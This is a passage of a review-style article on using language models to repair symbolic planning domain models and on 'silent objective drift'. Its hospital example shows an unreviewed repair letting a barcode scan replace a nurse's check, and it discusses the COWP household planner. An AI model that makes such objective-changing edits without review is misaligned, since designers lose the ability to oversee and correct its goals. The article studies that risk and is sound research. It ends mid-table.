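# Language-model repair of planning domain models and the risk of silent objective drift

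## Symbolic planning models and why they fail

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. A symbolic planner does this by searching a formal model, usually written by hand, that lists the available actions, what each requires and what each changes. These models leave things out, and when an omission makes a plan fail, someone has to repair the model by editing it until the failure goes away. In the last few years, researchers have started giving that job to language models.

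An edit that removes a failure may also open a shortcut the designer meant to forbid or drop a requirement the designer cared about, and the planner will still return valid plans. If such edits accumulate without human review, the system can end up pursuing a goal its designer never chose, an outcome called silent objective drift. Understanding how this could happen requires knowing what a planning model contains and what designers tend to leave out.

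### States, actions and plans

Most planners read models in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) introduced the language in *PDDL* for a planning competition and meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, without advice on how to search. A PDDL model consists of a domain model, which describes the actions and stays the same from task to task, and a problem file, which gives one task's objects, initial state and goal.

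Here is an action for a robot that takes parcels across a river in a rowing boat:

```
(:action row
   :parameters   (?b - boat ?from ?to - bank)
   :precondition (and (at ?b ?from) (rower-in ?b))
   :effect       (and (at ?b ?to) (not (at ?b ?from))))
```

The first line names the action. The second lists the things it involves, one boat and two river banks; a question mark marks a variable, and the word after the hyphen gives its type. The third line lists the preconditions, the facts that must be true before the robot can row: the boat is at the bank it leaves from, and there is a rower in it. The last line gives the effects. The boat is now at the other bank, and "not" deletes the fact that it was at the first.

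A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Suppose the state s contains three facts: the boat is at the west bank, a rower is in the boat, and a parcel is in the boat. The planner fills the variables with actual objects and applies a fixed rule, which Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, write with four sets per action: positive preconditions (pre⁺), negative preconditions (pre⁻), added facts (eff⁺) and deleted facts (eff⁻). The action applies in s when s contains all of pre⁺ and none of pre⁻. The new state is then

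s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

or in words, s without the deleted facts, plus the added ones. Rowing east removes "the boat is at the west bank" and adds "the boat is at the east bank". The rower and the parcel stay in the boat, because a fact persists until some effect changes it.

That persistence is convenient but a common source of mistakes. Suppose the designer wrote a loading action that puts the parcel in the boat but forgot to delete the fact that the parcel is on the west bank. After loading, the parcel is in two places, and the planner has no rule against that. It could meet the goal of having the parcel on the west bank by loading it and rowing away.

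The goal is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing all of these facts, where each action can be applied in the state left by the one before. Any fact outside the goal may be true or false in that final state.

The names in a planning model do not affect the planner. The tutorial *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that a predicate (the template for a fact, such as "at" or "rower-in") gets its meaning entirely from the actions that change it and the instances listed in the initial state. The designer could rename "rower-in" to "p17" throughout and get the same plans. Renaming does affect language models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several of them 360 planning tasks, then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 245 solved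 tasks to 231, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152, while the classical planners performed the same. So a language model uses information in the names that the formal model does not contain. Most of the case for using a language model to repair a planning model rests on its ability to use this information.

A domain model can also contain errors that people easily overlook. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), which presents a system that writes and then refines domain models, gives the example of a generated model with both "tile-clear" and "tile-free". A human reader takes these to mean the same thing, but the planner treats them as unrelated, so an action that makes a tile clear does not make it free.

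### What the planner's guarantee covers

Classical planners are sound, meaning they return only valid plans, and complete, meaning they find a plan whenever one exists. Both properties are relative to the model, because validity is judged by applying the rule above to the facts and actions somebody wrote down. If the boat has no oars and the model has no predicate for oars, the plan to row across still counts as valid.

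Better planners do not correct errors in the domain model. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier language models, prompted to produce plans directly, now compete with the best classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the strongest classical planner solved 234. Because language models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness, they ran every plan through VAL, a program that checks plans against the PDDL files. VAL can detect a language model's mistake at step 40 of a plan, but not an error in the files themselves.

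The same limit applies to proofs that no plan exists. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a system in which exhaustive search can certify that no sequence of calls will complete a request, and states that the certificate holds "only for the compiled model". An undeclared capability cannot enable an action, however useful it would be. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a similar gap during execution. Resetting a circuit breaker may fail every time, even though all its declared preconditions hold, because the cause lies outside the declared facts. The paper's safety theorem still holds under such a fault, but its guarantee of finishing the task does not. Completion then depends on the planner composing diagnostic actions outside the declared model.

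Bercher and colleagues use an older classification that distinguishes "runnable" models, which parse correctly and let a planner solve at least some problems, from "proven" models, which meet the application's requirements. A planner alone can establish that a model is runnable, but establishing that it is proven takes some source of information about what the application requires.

### Why the list of preconditions never ends

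McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, gave the standard argument that even a careful designer cannot write a complete model. He called this the qualification problem. A rowing boat can be used to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. A designer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

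McCarthy also tells a story about the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which six people must cross a river in a two-seat boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The solver proposes walking to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When the poser excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. Shown the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle left out both ways of reaching the goal, such as the bridge and the helicopter, and possible obstacles, such as the leak and the monster. Planning models have the same gaps, in the form of missing actions and missing preconditions.

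McCarthy proposed letting a program assume that nothing prevents an action except what follows from the known facts, and withdraw the conclusion if a new fact turns up. This works as a rule of inference in a river-crossing puzzle, where by convention nothing unmentioned exists, but McCarthy treats it as a conjecture for someone at a real river. Ordinary PDDL adopts the puzzle convention, so an action is available whenever its listed preconditions hold. Ghallab and colleagues did include a flag in the original language for actions whose preconditions the designer does not fully know. The planner can use these actions only inside larger routines the designer has already approved.

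A related convention, which Reiter (1977) named the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*, treats any fact that the data do not establish as false. Reiter's example is a table recording which of four teachers teach which of three students. If someone asks who does not teach student B, the answer under strict logic is nobody, because the table does not rule out unrecorded pairings. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers whom the table does not pair with B. The convention saves a lot of writing because false facts usually far outnumber true ones, but Reiter stated explicitly that it presumes total knowledge of the domain.

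PDDL makes the closed-world assumption by default, so every fact missing from the initial state counts as false. As a result, two repairs that mean the same in English can behave differently. Suppose a boat sinks and someone decides that the row action should require a boat without leaks. If they add the precondition `(watertight ?b)`, no boat can move until somebody adds a watertight fact to each problem file. If they add `(not (leaking ?b))` instead, every boat can still move, including the one that sank, until somebody records a leak.

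### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes the planner finds no plan. In the river example, this happens if the designer forgets to list the rower in the initial state. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, suggest that this may be the hardest kind of failure for people to fix, because there is no plan to look at. A precondition may be too strict, an action or fact may be missing, or the goal may be impossible. The cause may also lie in the planner, since some planners implicitly require all the arguments of an action to be different objects, which can make a correct problem unsolvable. A search that runs out of time does not establish that no plan exists. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* reports timeouts and unsolvable problems separately. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* counts both as planning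 failures and passes the planner's feedback to a group of language-model agents that guide the next revision. This could lead to unnecessary edits to a correct model that is merely slow to search.

In other cases the planner returns a plan that fails when the robot carries it out. For example, the robot gets into the boat and there are no oars. The failed action and the state it failed in provide at least some evidence for a repair. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) links this kind of failure and the previous one to opposite errors in a model extracted from a trained neural network. (STRIPS is the simplest subset of PDDL.) Plans failed when the model wrongly allowed an action, and the planner could fail to find a plan when the model wrongly forbade an action that the task needed. Adding a precondition to fix a failed plan can therefore leave another task without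 a plan, and removing one to make a task solvable can allow plans that fail when carried out.

Some failures of these two kinds do not require a change to the actions. In *UniDomain* (2025), a system that builds PDDL models for robots from recorded demonstrations, missing actions or predicates accounted for 33.3% of online planning failures and misread goals for 13.3%. The remaining 53.4% were visual errors, in which the system mislocated or misclassified an object and so started from a false initial state. The proportions will vary between systems, but these figures from one system suggest that a repair procedure that always edits the domain model would often edit the wrong thing.

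A plan can also work exactly as the model predicts and still not be what anyone wanted. Suppose the parcel holds medicine for a clinic, but the goal requires only that it be on the east bank. The robot rows across, leaves the parcel on the bank and stops without taking it to the clinic. Every action succeeds and the goal is satisfied, so no error message triggers a repair. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) lists several ways a language model can produce this result when it writes the PDDL itself. It may weaken the goal, omit constraints, change the types of objects or distort the actions, and the problem can still be solvable. The paper's evaluation detects such changes by comparing the generated goals, objects and actions with a reference version of the task. Robots working outside a benchmark, such as in someone's kitchen, usually have no such reference.

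Designers can guard against some unwanted plans by stating what must not happen. The 1998 version of PDDL included safety constraints, which Ghallab and colleagues illustrate with a software agent that must not delete files without a backup on tape. The protection is fairly weak, because a plan may violate a constraint along the way as long as the constraint holds again by the end, and the agent need not fix violations that already existed. Most planners also support little beyond the STRIPS subset, and designers still have to think of each constraint first, which brings back McCarthy's difficulty.

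### Language models and the atomic edit

Writing and maintaining these models takes scarce expertise. Bercher and colleagues call it tedious and error-prone even for specialists, and Caglar and colleagues describe the difficulty of obtaining domain models as a bottleneck for the whole technology. Search algorithms can propose repairs, but many different repairs usually pass the same formal test, for instance that a plan now exists. A repair that passes its test is sound. It is also faithful if the designer would accept it as what the model was meant to represent. A search that uses only the formal test has no basis for preferring one sound repair to another. For example, if the robot cannot cross the river, adding a rower to the initial state and deleting the need for a rower both make a plan possible. A language model was trained on a lot of text about boats, kitchens and offices, so it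 has some basis for rating the first repair as more plausible. Language models are attractive mainly for this reason, and because they can supply conditions nobody listed. The idea caught on quickly, and *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) covers about 80 papers on using language models to build or refine planning models.

Comparing repairs requires a unit. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, define an atomic repair, or atomic edit, by four choices:

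- an action, such as row;
- a predicate that the domain model already declares;
- a place in the action, which can be its positive preconditions, negative preconditions, added facts or deleted facts;
- an operation, either add or remove.

So each pair of action and predicate allows eight forms of edit. If the river model declares a predicate "has-oars", adding "(has-oars ?b)" to the positive preconditions of row is one atomic edit. The predicate may use only the action's own variables, so an edit to row can mention the boat in use and the two banks, but not any other boat. A repair is a set of atomic edits in which no two cancel each other, and applying them in any order gives the same model.

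If the model has no predicate for oars, no atomic edit can add the missing condition, so some systems allow other kinds of edits. Bercher and colleagues describe a system by Chen and colleagues in which a language model corrects preconditions after a failed plan and can also create new objects and predicates. Other systems add whole actions or subgoals. Atomic edits do not change the problem file or the goal written in it, but they can still change what the system's plans bring about.

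## How a change to the action model can change the objective

Whether an atomic edit changes the objective depends on what the designer wanted, and we have to describe that in terms that do not change when someone edits the model.

### Intent and drift

The written goal alone cannot describe the objective, because the meaning of its facts depends on the actions that can make them true. If a goal contains "verified" and a repair adds "verified" to the effects of a second action, the goal's wording stays the same, but a plan can now satisfy it without the original action.

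Drift is better defined in terms of plans. For a given task, the designer's *intent* is the set of plans the designer would accept if they knew what each plan would actually do. The *permitted* plans are those that reach the goal according to the model, and the *chosen* plan is the one the planner returns, usually the one with the lowest cost. *Drift* occurs when the permitted plans or the chosen plan move away from the intent while the written goal stays the same.

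If I is the intent (the plans the designer would accept) and P is the set of plans the model permits, the model can be wrong in two ways. P may contain plans the designer would reject, and I may contain plans the model rules out. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair tool built around nearly the same pair of errors. A user gives it "positive" plans, which ought to work but are invalid in the flawed model, and "negative" plans, which the model accepts but which fail in reality. The tool searches for the smallest set of edits that admits all the positive plans and blocks all the negative ones. Its standard is whether a plan can be carried out. Intent is stricter because it also excludes plans that can be carried out but that nobody wants, such as leaving the clinic's medicine on the river bank.

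Nobody can write I down in full, so the definition serves as a standard for judging repairs, but a system can't compute it. Bercher and colleagues warn that a repair made to admit one plan may unpredictably exclude others. They also warn that checking whether one set of solutions contains another, as when comparing P before and after a repair, can be computationally very hard. However, the form of an edit is often enough to tell whether P can grow or shrink, without comparing the sets.

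### Restricting and loosening edits

Adding a positive or negative precondition to an action can remove plans but cannot create new ones. The action's effects stay the same, so any sequence of actions that is executable after the change was already executable before it and passes through the same states.

Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) prove a broader result in *Planning Task Shielding*. If a model's preconditions are all positive, adding preconditions, removing add effects or adding delete effects can remove plans but never create new ones. In their proof, when the same plan runs in both models, each state in the edited model is a subset of the corresponding state in the original, so the original model permits every action that the edited one does.

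The same comparison, run the other way, covers an edit that adds a positive effect. After the edited action, the model is in a state u that contains the old state s and perhaps one more fact. Nguyen (2026), in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, states the property that finishes the argument, for any action a with positive preconditions:

pre(a) ⊆ s ⊆ u  ⟹  a is applicable in u, and s[a] ⊆ u[a]

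Here s[a] is the state that results from taking action a in state s. Every later action in the plan is still available, and each leads to a state that contains everything the old state at that step did. The final state therefore still contains the goal, so every old plan still works, and new ones may become possible.

This result no longer holds if actions can have negative preconditions. For example, a robot may be allowed to enter a corridor only if it is not occupied. If a repair adds "occupied" to the effects of a cleaning action, every plan in which the robot cleans a corridor and then drives through it becomes invalid, although the repair only added a fact. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, notes the same limit for the common shortcut of removing all delete effects from a model, which simplifies a task only if all formulas are free of negation. STRIPS effects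 do not depend on the state, so the old and new runs of a plan can differ only in the added fact. The old plans therefore remain valid if no precondition or goal requires that fact to be false, even if the model contains other negations.

| Edit to the action model | All preconditions and goals positive | Negative preconditions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Add a precondition | can only remove plans | can only remove plans |
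| Remove a precondition | can only add plans | can only add plans |
| Add a new action | can only add plans | can only add plans |
| Add a positive effect, or remove a deleted fact | can only add plans | can do both |
| Remove a positive effect, or add a deleted fact | can only remove plans | can do both |

The type of failure largely determines the type of edit. When the planner finds no plan, adding a precondition doesn't help because, as Bercher and colleagues note, it can never make an action applicable. In *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot repair a domain to make a given plan work, either by removing a condition or an effect or by adding an effect. Unsolvable tasks therefore lead mostly to edits that loosen the model, which then permits plans that nobody has examined.

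Restricting edits are safer in this respect, but they can still be unfaithful. Pozanco and colleagues give the example of a company's approval workflow in which an application should never be both approved and escalated. The original model allows a plan that submits the application, escalates it, then approves it directly. One repair adds a precondition to direct approval, that the client is safe. Another removes "escalated" from the effects of the escalation action. Both are single restricting edits that block the bad plan, but the second does so by deleting the record that the application was escalated.

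An edit that restricts the model can also change which plan the planner selects. If the edit rules out an acceptable plan that used to be optimal, the planner selects the best remaining plan, which may be one the designer would reject. That plan was already valid under the model, but nobody noticed because the planner never selected it.

### Goal edits

Formally, a goal is much like a precondition. Pozanco and colleagues append a dummy action to the end of each plan, with the goal facts as its preconditions and no effects, so that reaching the goal means being able to take this last action. Dropping a fact from the goal therefore removes a precondition, which can only add permitted plans, while adding a fact can only remove them. Changing the weights on optional goals affects only which of the permitted plans is chosen.

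Goal edits should still be treated separately, because people write down what they want in the goal and a reviewer would look there first. If a repair deletes "verified" from a two-line goal, anyone who compares the old and new files will see it. Pozanco and colleagues protect the goal with a constraint that stops their procedure from adding preconditions to the dummy action. A repair loop that accepts any change producing a plan has no such protection, and dropping an awkward goal fact is often the quickest way to get a plan.

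Although an extra goal fact only removes plans, it may not be harmless, because every remaining plan must bring that fact about. If a robot is meant to make tea and a tidy cupboard is added to its goal, it will tidy the cupboard before it finishes.

### A nurse, two corridors and a barcode scanner

Consider a hospital robot that must deliver medicine after a nurse has verified it. The relevant part of its domain model has two actions:

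```
(:action nurse-verify
   :parameters   (?m - medicine ?n - nurse)
   :precondition (and (in-pharmacy ?m) (on-duty ?n))
   :effect       (verified ?m))

(:action carry
   :parameters   (?m - medicine ?c - corridor)
   :precondition (and (in-pharmacy ?m) (verified ?m))
   :effect       (and (delivered ?m) (not (in-pharmacy ?m))))
```

A third action, scan, reads the barcode and records that the label matches the order. The goal is that the medicine is both verified and delivered. There is one package, one nurse and two corridors, A and B. A nurse's check takes 5 units of time, a scan takes 1, corridor A takes 2 and corridor B takes 3. Only two plans in the model reach the goal without superfluous steps. The nurse checks the medicine in both, and the robot uses corridor A in one and corridor B in the other.

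The robot slips in corridor A because the floor is wet. The model already has a predicate "dry", which sensors keep up to date, but the carry action does not require it. A repair adds `(dry ?c)` to the preconditions of carry. This restricting edit is faithful because the designer would not have accepted a plan in which the robot falls.

Then the nurse goes off duty, and no plan is left. The model is correct and the hospital needs a nurse, so this is one of the cases where someone should change the world rather than the model. But the planner's output is the same as it would be for a faulty model, so the repair system looks for an edit. It adds "verified" to the effects of scan. A plan now exists, and the repair is sound.

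| Situation | Permitted plans | Acceptable plans | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse on duty, both corridors dry | 2 | 2 | nurse, corridor A (cost 7) |
| Corridor A wet, carry requires a dry corridor | 1 | 1 | nurse, corridor B (cost 8) |
| Nurse off duty | 0 | 0 | none |
| Scan counts as verification | 1 | 0 | scan, corridor B (cost 4) |
| Nurse back on duty | 2 | 1 | scan, corridor B (cost 4) |

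The last row is troubling because an acceptable plan is available again, but the planner still chooses the scan, which has a lower action cost. The nurse was absent for only a few hours, but the edit was made to the domain model, which carries over from task to task, so the nurse checks nothing from then on. The goal still requires verified medicine, every plan is valid, and a reviewer who compared the old and new goals would find no difference.

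Perhaps the hospital would accept a scan when no nurse is available. A faithful edit would then add the precondition that no nurse is on duty, so plans could no longer use the scan once a nurse returned. Without that one precondition, the emergency exception becomes a permanent change of policy, yet both versions pass a test that checks only whether a plan exists.

### How errors accumulate

A system in use for months may make many repairs. COWP, a planner for household robots, adds commonsense rules as new situations block its plans. If, for illustration, each edit is faithful with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, then n edits are all faithful with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.60 for 10 edits and 0.36 for 20. A 95% chance that all 20 are faithful would require a probability of 0.997 for each edit. A repair system that looks reliable on single edits could therefore still leave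 unfaithful edits in a model it repairs many times.

Errors in the edits are probably not independent, because a language model that makes all the repairs may repeat the same misunderstanding. In the extreme case, all 20 edits to a domain model are faithful with probability 0.95 and all 20 are unfaithful with probability 0.05. The expected number of unfaithful edits is still one, as it is under independence, but those edits are concentrated in a few domain models, which are ruined.

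Edits also create the need for further edits. Pozanco and colleagues warn that fixing a flaw locally may open new ones elsewhere and start a tedious cycle. For example, an overly strict precondition leaves some later task without a plan, which prompts another edit to loosen it. A language model that reads a domain file in which a barcode scan already counts as verification may also be more likely to accept other automatic checks. One unfaithful edit would then make another more likely, and 0.36 would be too optimistic if the first edit was faithful with probability 0.95 and later ones with a lower probability. However, a later repair may happen to undo an earlier mistake, so the final model can be faithful even if one of the edits was not.

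Judging edits one at a time can also miss changes to the objective, because edits that are each faithful to it can violate it in combination. Suppose medicine must stay out of a hospital's public lobby. One repair lets a robot hand medicine to a second robot, which works only in staff areas. Another repair, proposed when the second robot carries only linen, lets that robot drive through the lobby. A designer could reasonably approve either edit alone, but together they allow medicine to travel through the lobby.

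### Goals that depend on beliefs

The designer of the hospital robot probably left "checked by a nurse" out of the goal because, in the original model, only a nurse's check could make medicine verified. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) builds a theory on this kind of omission. People choose a goal by thinking about what the agent will do in response, so the goal they state depends on what they believe about the agent and its domain.

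In one example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are stale and at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but never thought of the stale leaves. Let D be the robot's domain model, G the stated goal and G\* everything the user actually wants. G is misaligned with G\* if D allows some sequence of actions that leads from the robot's initial state to a state containing all of G but not all of G\*.

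Because the definition includes D, someone who edits D can turn an aligned goal into a misaligned one without changing G or G\*. In the hospital example, suppose G\* also contains the fact "nurse-checked", which only the nurse's action makes true. Before the scan edit, every sequence that made the medicine verified also made it nurse-checked, so the stated goal was aligned. After the edit, a scan can make the medicine verified without making it nurse-checked, so the goal is no longer aligned. Adding a precondition could not have caused this, because it only makes some sequences unavailable and doesn't change the outcomes of the rest.

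*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people tend not to ask for bottleneck states, which every route to the goal passes through, because they expect them to happen anyway. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for directions to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city centre, but the agent knows about the metro and plans a route underground. The nurse's check was also a bottleneck until the scan edit opened a way around it.

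Asking the user "is that all you want?" does not help much. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the question is bound to fail, because nobody who orders tea would remember to say that it should contain water. People can answer questions about a particular fact, and the difficulty is choosing which facts to ask about. Their algorithm starts from a plan that the user supplies. For the tea, this involves fetching a ladder to reach the good leaves, and the robot cannot climb ladders. But the robot can simulate the plan in the user's model of the robot, and the resulting state must contain everything in G\*. If the robot can reach that whole state by other means, it need not ask anything. Otherwise it ranks the facts f partly by how likely each is to belong to the goal:

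p(f ∈ G\*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(user's plan) − C(best plan for G and f)|)

C is the cost of a plan, the best plan is the lowest-cost one in the user's model, and β reflects how rationally the user plans. A fact is a likely goal if including it in the goal would make the user's plan look efficient. For example, a user who plans to fetch a ladder probably wants the good leaves, because fetching it would be a waste of time if any tea would do.

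In tests on 25 benchmark problems with a simulated user, the algorithm asked no questions on 13. On one of the others, it asked an average of 29 questions out of a possible 55. The method assumes that the robot has the user's model of the robot. This is a strong assumption in a kitchen but a much weaker one for repair, because a designer's beliefs about a domain model presumably match the last version they reviewed, which someone could save. A program can then measure the gap between that version and the current model, which grows with each unreviewed repair.

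Language models do not seem to close this gap unprompted. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave several open-weight models both versions of a planning problem and the user's plan, but left out some of the user's goals. None of the models asked a question on its own. In the best result, Qwen3.5-27B recovered the complete set of goals in 52% of problems on a planetary rover domain. On a satellite domain, it did so in 12%.

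The researchers then told the models to ask questions, and a second language model answered in place of the user. On block-stacking problems, this raised Gemma-4-26B's score from 13% to 42% with one wording of the prompt, but Qwen's score on the rover problems dropped from 52% to 37%. The share of Qwen's answers that contained goals the user did not have rose from 11% to 36% after the questions. These are fairly small models and the stand-in user sometimes gave wrong answers, so stronger models with real users might do better. Still, the invented goals are a reason to be cautious about letting a repair system add goal facts whenever it is unsure what the user meant.

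### Whether correcting a false belief changes the objective

One could object that much of this is not drift. If the designer had a false belief about the hospital, or the tourist had one about the city, a repair that corrects the belief gives the system a better way to pursue the same objective.

This is right for the wet corridor, and it is consistent with the definition of drift. The designer wanted deliveries to arrive, and the repair brought the permitted plans closer to that goal.

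The objection does not apply to the barcode edit, because no fact about the hospital makes a scan a verification. The designer used "verified" to mean the result of a nurse's check, and the edit changed that meaning. The edit looks like a correction only to someone who relies on the word's ordinary English meaning, and the main reason to use a language model here is that it can use the English meanings of words.

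The metro is a harder case because it exists and the tourist was wrong not to expect it, yet adding it to the model still changes what the request brings about. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a formal version with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches designs a reward that, in their own model, makes the agent press the switch they think is safe. In the real domain, the same reward leads to the unsafe state, and a reward that works there would look wrong to the supervisor. No single reward works in both models, so there is no "true" reward for the agent to recover. The expectation behind the reward, that the agent reaches the safe state and avoids the unsafe one, still applies in both.

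The proof assumes that the agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so it can earn reward only for pressing switches. If the supervisor could reward being in the safe state directly, one reward would work in both models. This suggests that the objection holds when the goal names the very thing the designer cares about. Correcting the action model is then harmless, because the planner finds another route to the same goal. But if the goal names a stand-in that led to the right result only because of how the old model worked, an accurate correction can break that connection. For example, "get to the museum" names what a tourist wants if she wants to see the paintings, but it is a stand-in if she was looking forward to the walk, and the agent cannot tell from the request which is the case.

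Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the agent work with expectations, meaning states the user wants it to reach or avoid, and ask about those it cannot satisfy together. In their grid-world tests, the agent asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the problem. The method guarantees that the resulting behaviour violates no expectation. A simplified baseline that works from one inferred reward violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations.

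Expectations can also rest on false beliefs. The tourist might happily give up the river crossing on hearing about the metro. Intent therefore refers to what the designer would accept if they knew what each plan does. This leaves some cases open, since people may have no settled view of a plan they have never imagined. Tulli and colleagues assume that users can recognise a state they want when asked about it, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. That seems reasonable for the nurse's check, because a pharmacist who heard that the robot now accepts a barcode scan instead would immediately have an opinion.

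## COWP: adding commonsense rules when a household situation blocks a plan

COWP (Common sense-based Open-World Planning) is a planner for household robots that asks a language model what to do when a plan fails. The robot could ask its owner instead, but someone who wants a glass of water may not want to answer questions about cups. Ding, Zhang and colleagues described COWP in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023). An earlier version appeared in *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022).

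COWP handles "situations", which are unforeseen states of the world that could stop the robot from completing a task in the usual way, such as a cup being dirty or having cutlery in it. The system starts from a hand-written PDDL model and makes both restricting and loosening edits, often one right after the other.

### From a dirty cup to a bowl

The algorithm works as follows:

1. A classical planner computes a plan from the domain model and problem file.
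2. Before each action, COWP asks GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whether it is "suitable" for a robot to perform that action in the current situation. If the answer is yes, the robot goes ahead.
3. If the answer is no, COWP adds a precondition to the action and runs the planner again.
4. If the planner finds no plan, COWP asks GPT-3 whether the robot could suitably perform the action with some other available object. If the answer is yes, COWP adds a rule allowing this and runs the planner again.
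5. If there are no more rules to add and still no plan, COWP reports "no solution".

Suppose the task is to serve water. The original plan has seven steps, in which the robot finds a cup, finds the faucet, turns it on, grasps the cup, fills it, carries it to the dining room and puts it on the table. But the cup is dirty, and GPT-3 answers that filling it would not be suitable. COWP uses the language model again to turn the English description of the problem into a new predicate, "is_dirty", and adds it to the fill action. Without the robot and the locations, the edited action looks like this:

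```
(:action fill
   :parameters   (?c - cup ?f - faucet)
   :precondition (and (is_grasped ?c) (is_empty ?c) (is_on ?f)
                      (not (is_dirty ?c)))     ; added by COWP
   :effect       (and (is_filled ?c) (is_off ?f) (not (is_on ?f))))
```

COWP also adds `(is_dirty cup)` to the initial state. Because the new precondition is negative, the robot can still use any cup that nobody has recorded as dirty. Most designers would probably accept this edit.

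However, if the dirty cup is the only one, the planner now has no plan. Ding and colleagues mention that running a dishwasher could also solve the problem. If the domain model contained an action that deletes "is_dirty", the planner could wash the cup and fill it without further edits. But the language model has just introduced this predicate, so the designer's washing action will not delete it unless the designer happened to use the same name or that action is also edited. A restricting edit that introduces a new predicate can easily leave the planner with a condition that no action can satisfy.

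COWP responds by loosening the model. It asks whether it is suitable for a robot to fill a bowl with water, and after a yes it extends the fill action to bowls. One way to write this in PDDL is to change the type of the first parameter:

```
   :parameters   (?c - (either cup bowl) ?f - faucet)
```

Other parts of the model need matching changes, and the initial state needs the bowl's location. The planner then returns the same seven steps with a bowl in place of the cup. Ding and colleagues describe the model change as adding an "action effect", but it alters which objects the action can take. It works like adding a new action for filling bowls.

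The algorithm never rechecks whether the added precondition was right. If GPT-3 wrongly rejects a usable cup, the robot loses a good plan, and the attempt to recover may then permit a bad one.

### What counts as serving water

Ding and colleagues state the goal in English, as water being served to the user. How visible the substitution is depends on how that goal is written in PDDL. If the goal specifies a particular cup, serving a bowl cannot achieve it, so someone or something must edit the goal as well. If the goal requires only a filled container on the table, extending the fill action is enough, and the goal doesn't change. In the original model, this less specific goal guaranteed a cup because the robot could fill nothing else. The substitution removes that guarantee, much as the barcode edit removed the nurse's check.

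Whether this is drift depends on the user. A thirsty person may be happy with a bowl. Someone with weak hands may need a cup with a handle, and someone measuring water for a powdered medicine may need the cup with markings. The goal "serve water" and the answer to the question about filling a bowl are the same in all three cases.

The wording of the questions makes this harder to catch. The template for finding substitutes mentions the action and the object but leaves out the task. A bucket is suitable for filling with water, but not if somebody is going to drink from it. In a demonstration on a real robot, Ding and colleagues describe a more specific question about whether each object could be used for drinking water. They also found that the system performed worse when they replaced "suitable" with "possible" or "recommended" in the templates. "Possible" is a weaker test because a person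 can drink from a pan.

A third template includes the task again. When several substitutes would work, COWP lists them and asks GPT-3 which is most suitable for the task in the current situation. If the list includes a glass, a bowl and a measuring cup, GPT-3 should choose the glass. This step can filter out some bad answers to the earlier question, but it selects the best object on the list even if all of them are poor. The selection affects only the choice of plan, so the other rules can remain in the model.

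Small error rates also add up over many questions, as they do over many repairs. The simulator that Ding and colleagues used contains 86 objects and places half of them in each trial. If GPT-3 had an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each of 43 unsuitable objects, the chance that it would wrongly accept at least one would be about 58%.

### Twelve tasks and six judges

To test COWP, Ding and colleagues took 12 household tasks from an existing dataset, including setting a table, making coffee and washing a glass. They recruited 112 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them the steps of a task and asked what might go wrong at one step. Of the 1,224 responses, 1,085 were valid. The researchers removed irrelevant responses and those that described something that would not stop the robot, such as the glass being green. After they grouped similar answers, such as "broken" and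 "shattered", each task had 12 to 24 distinct situations, for a total of 202.

The simulator introduced a situation with probability 0.1 at each action. It also gave the robot accurate facts about what had gone wrong, so the results do not include perception errors. Each method had 150 trials per task, and those with a language model all used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.

| Method | How it works | Tasks completed | Situations handled |
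|---|---|---|---|
| COWP | classical planner with edits from GPT-3 | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ProgPrompt | GPT-3 writes a plan as a program with checks and fallbacks | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| External Knowledge | classical planner with a fixed source covering half the objects | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Inner Monologue | GPT-3 plans using text feedback from the environment | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Closed World | classical planner with no edits | 44.3% | 0.0% |
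| Zero-Shot Planners | GPT-3 plans without feedback | 10.2% | 0.0% |

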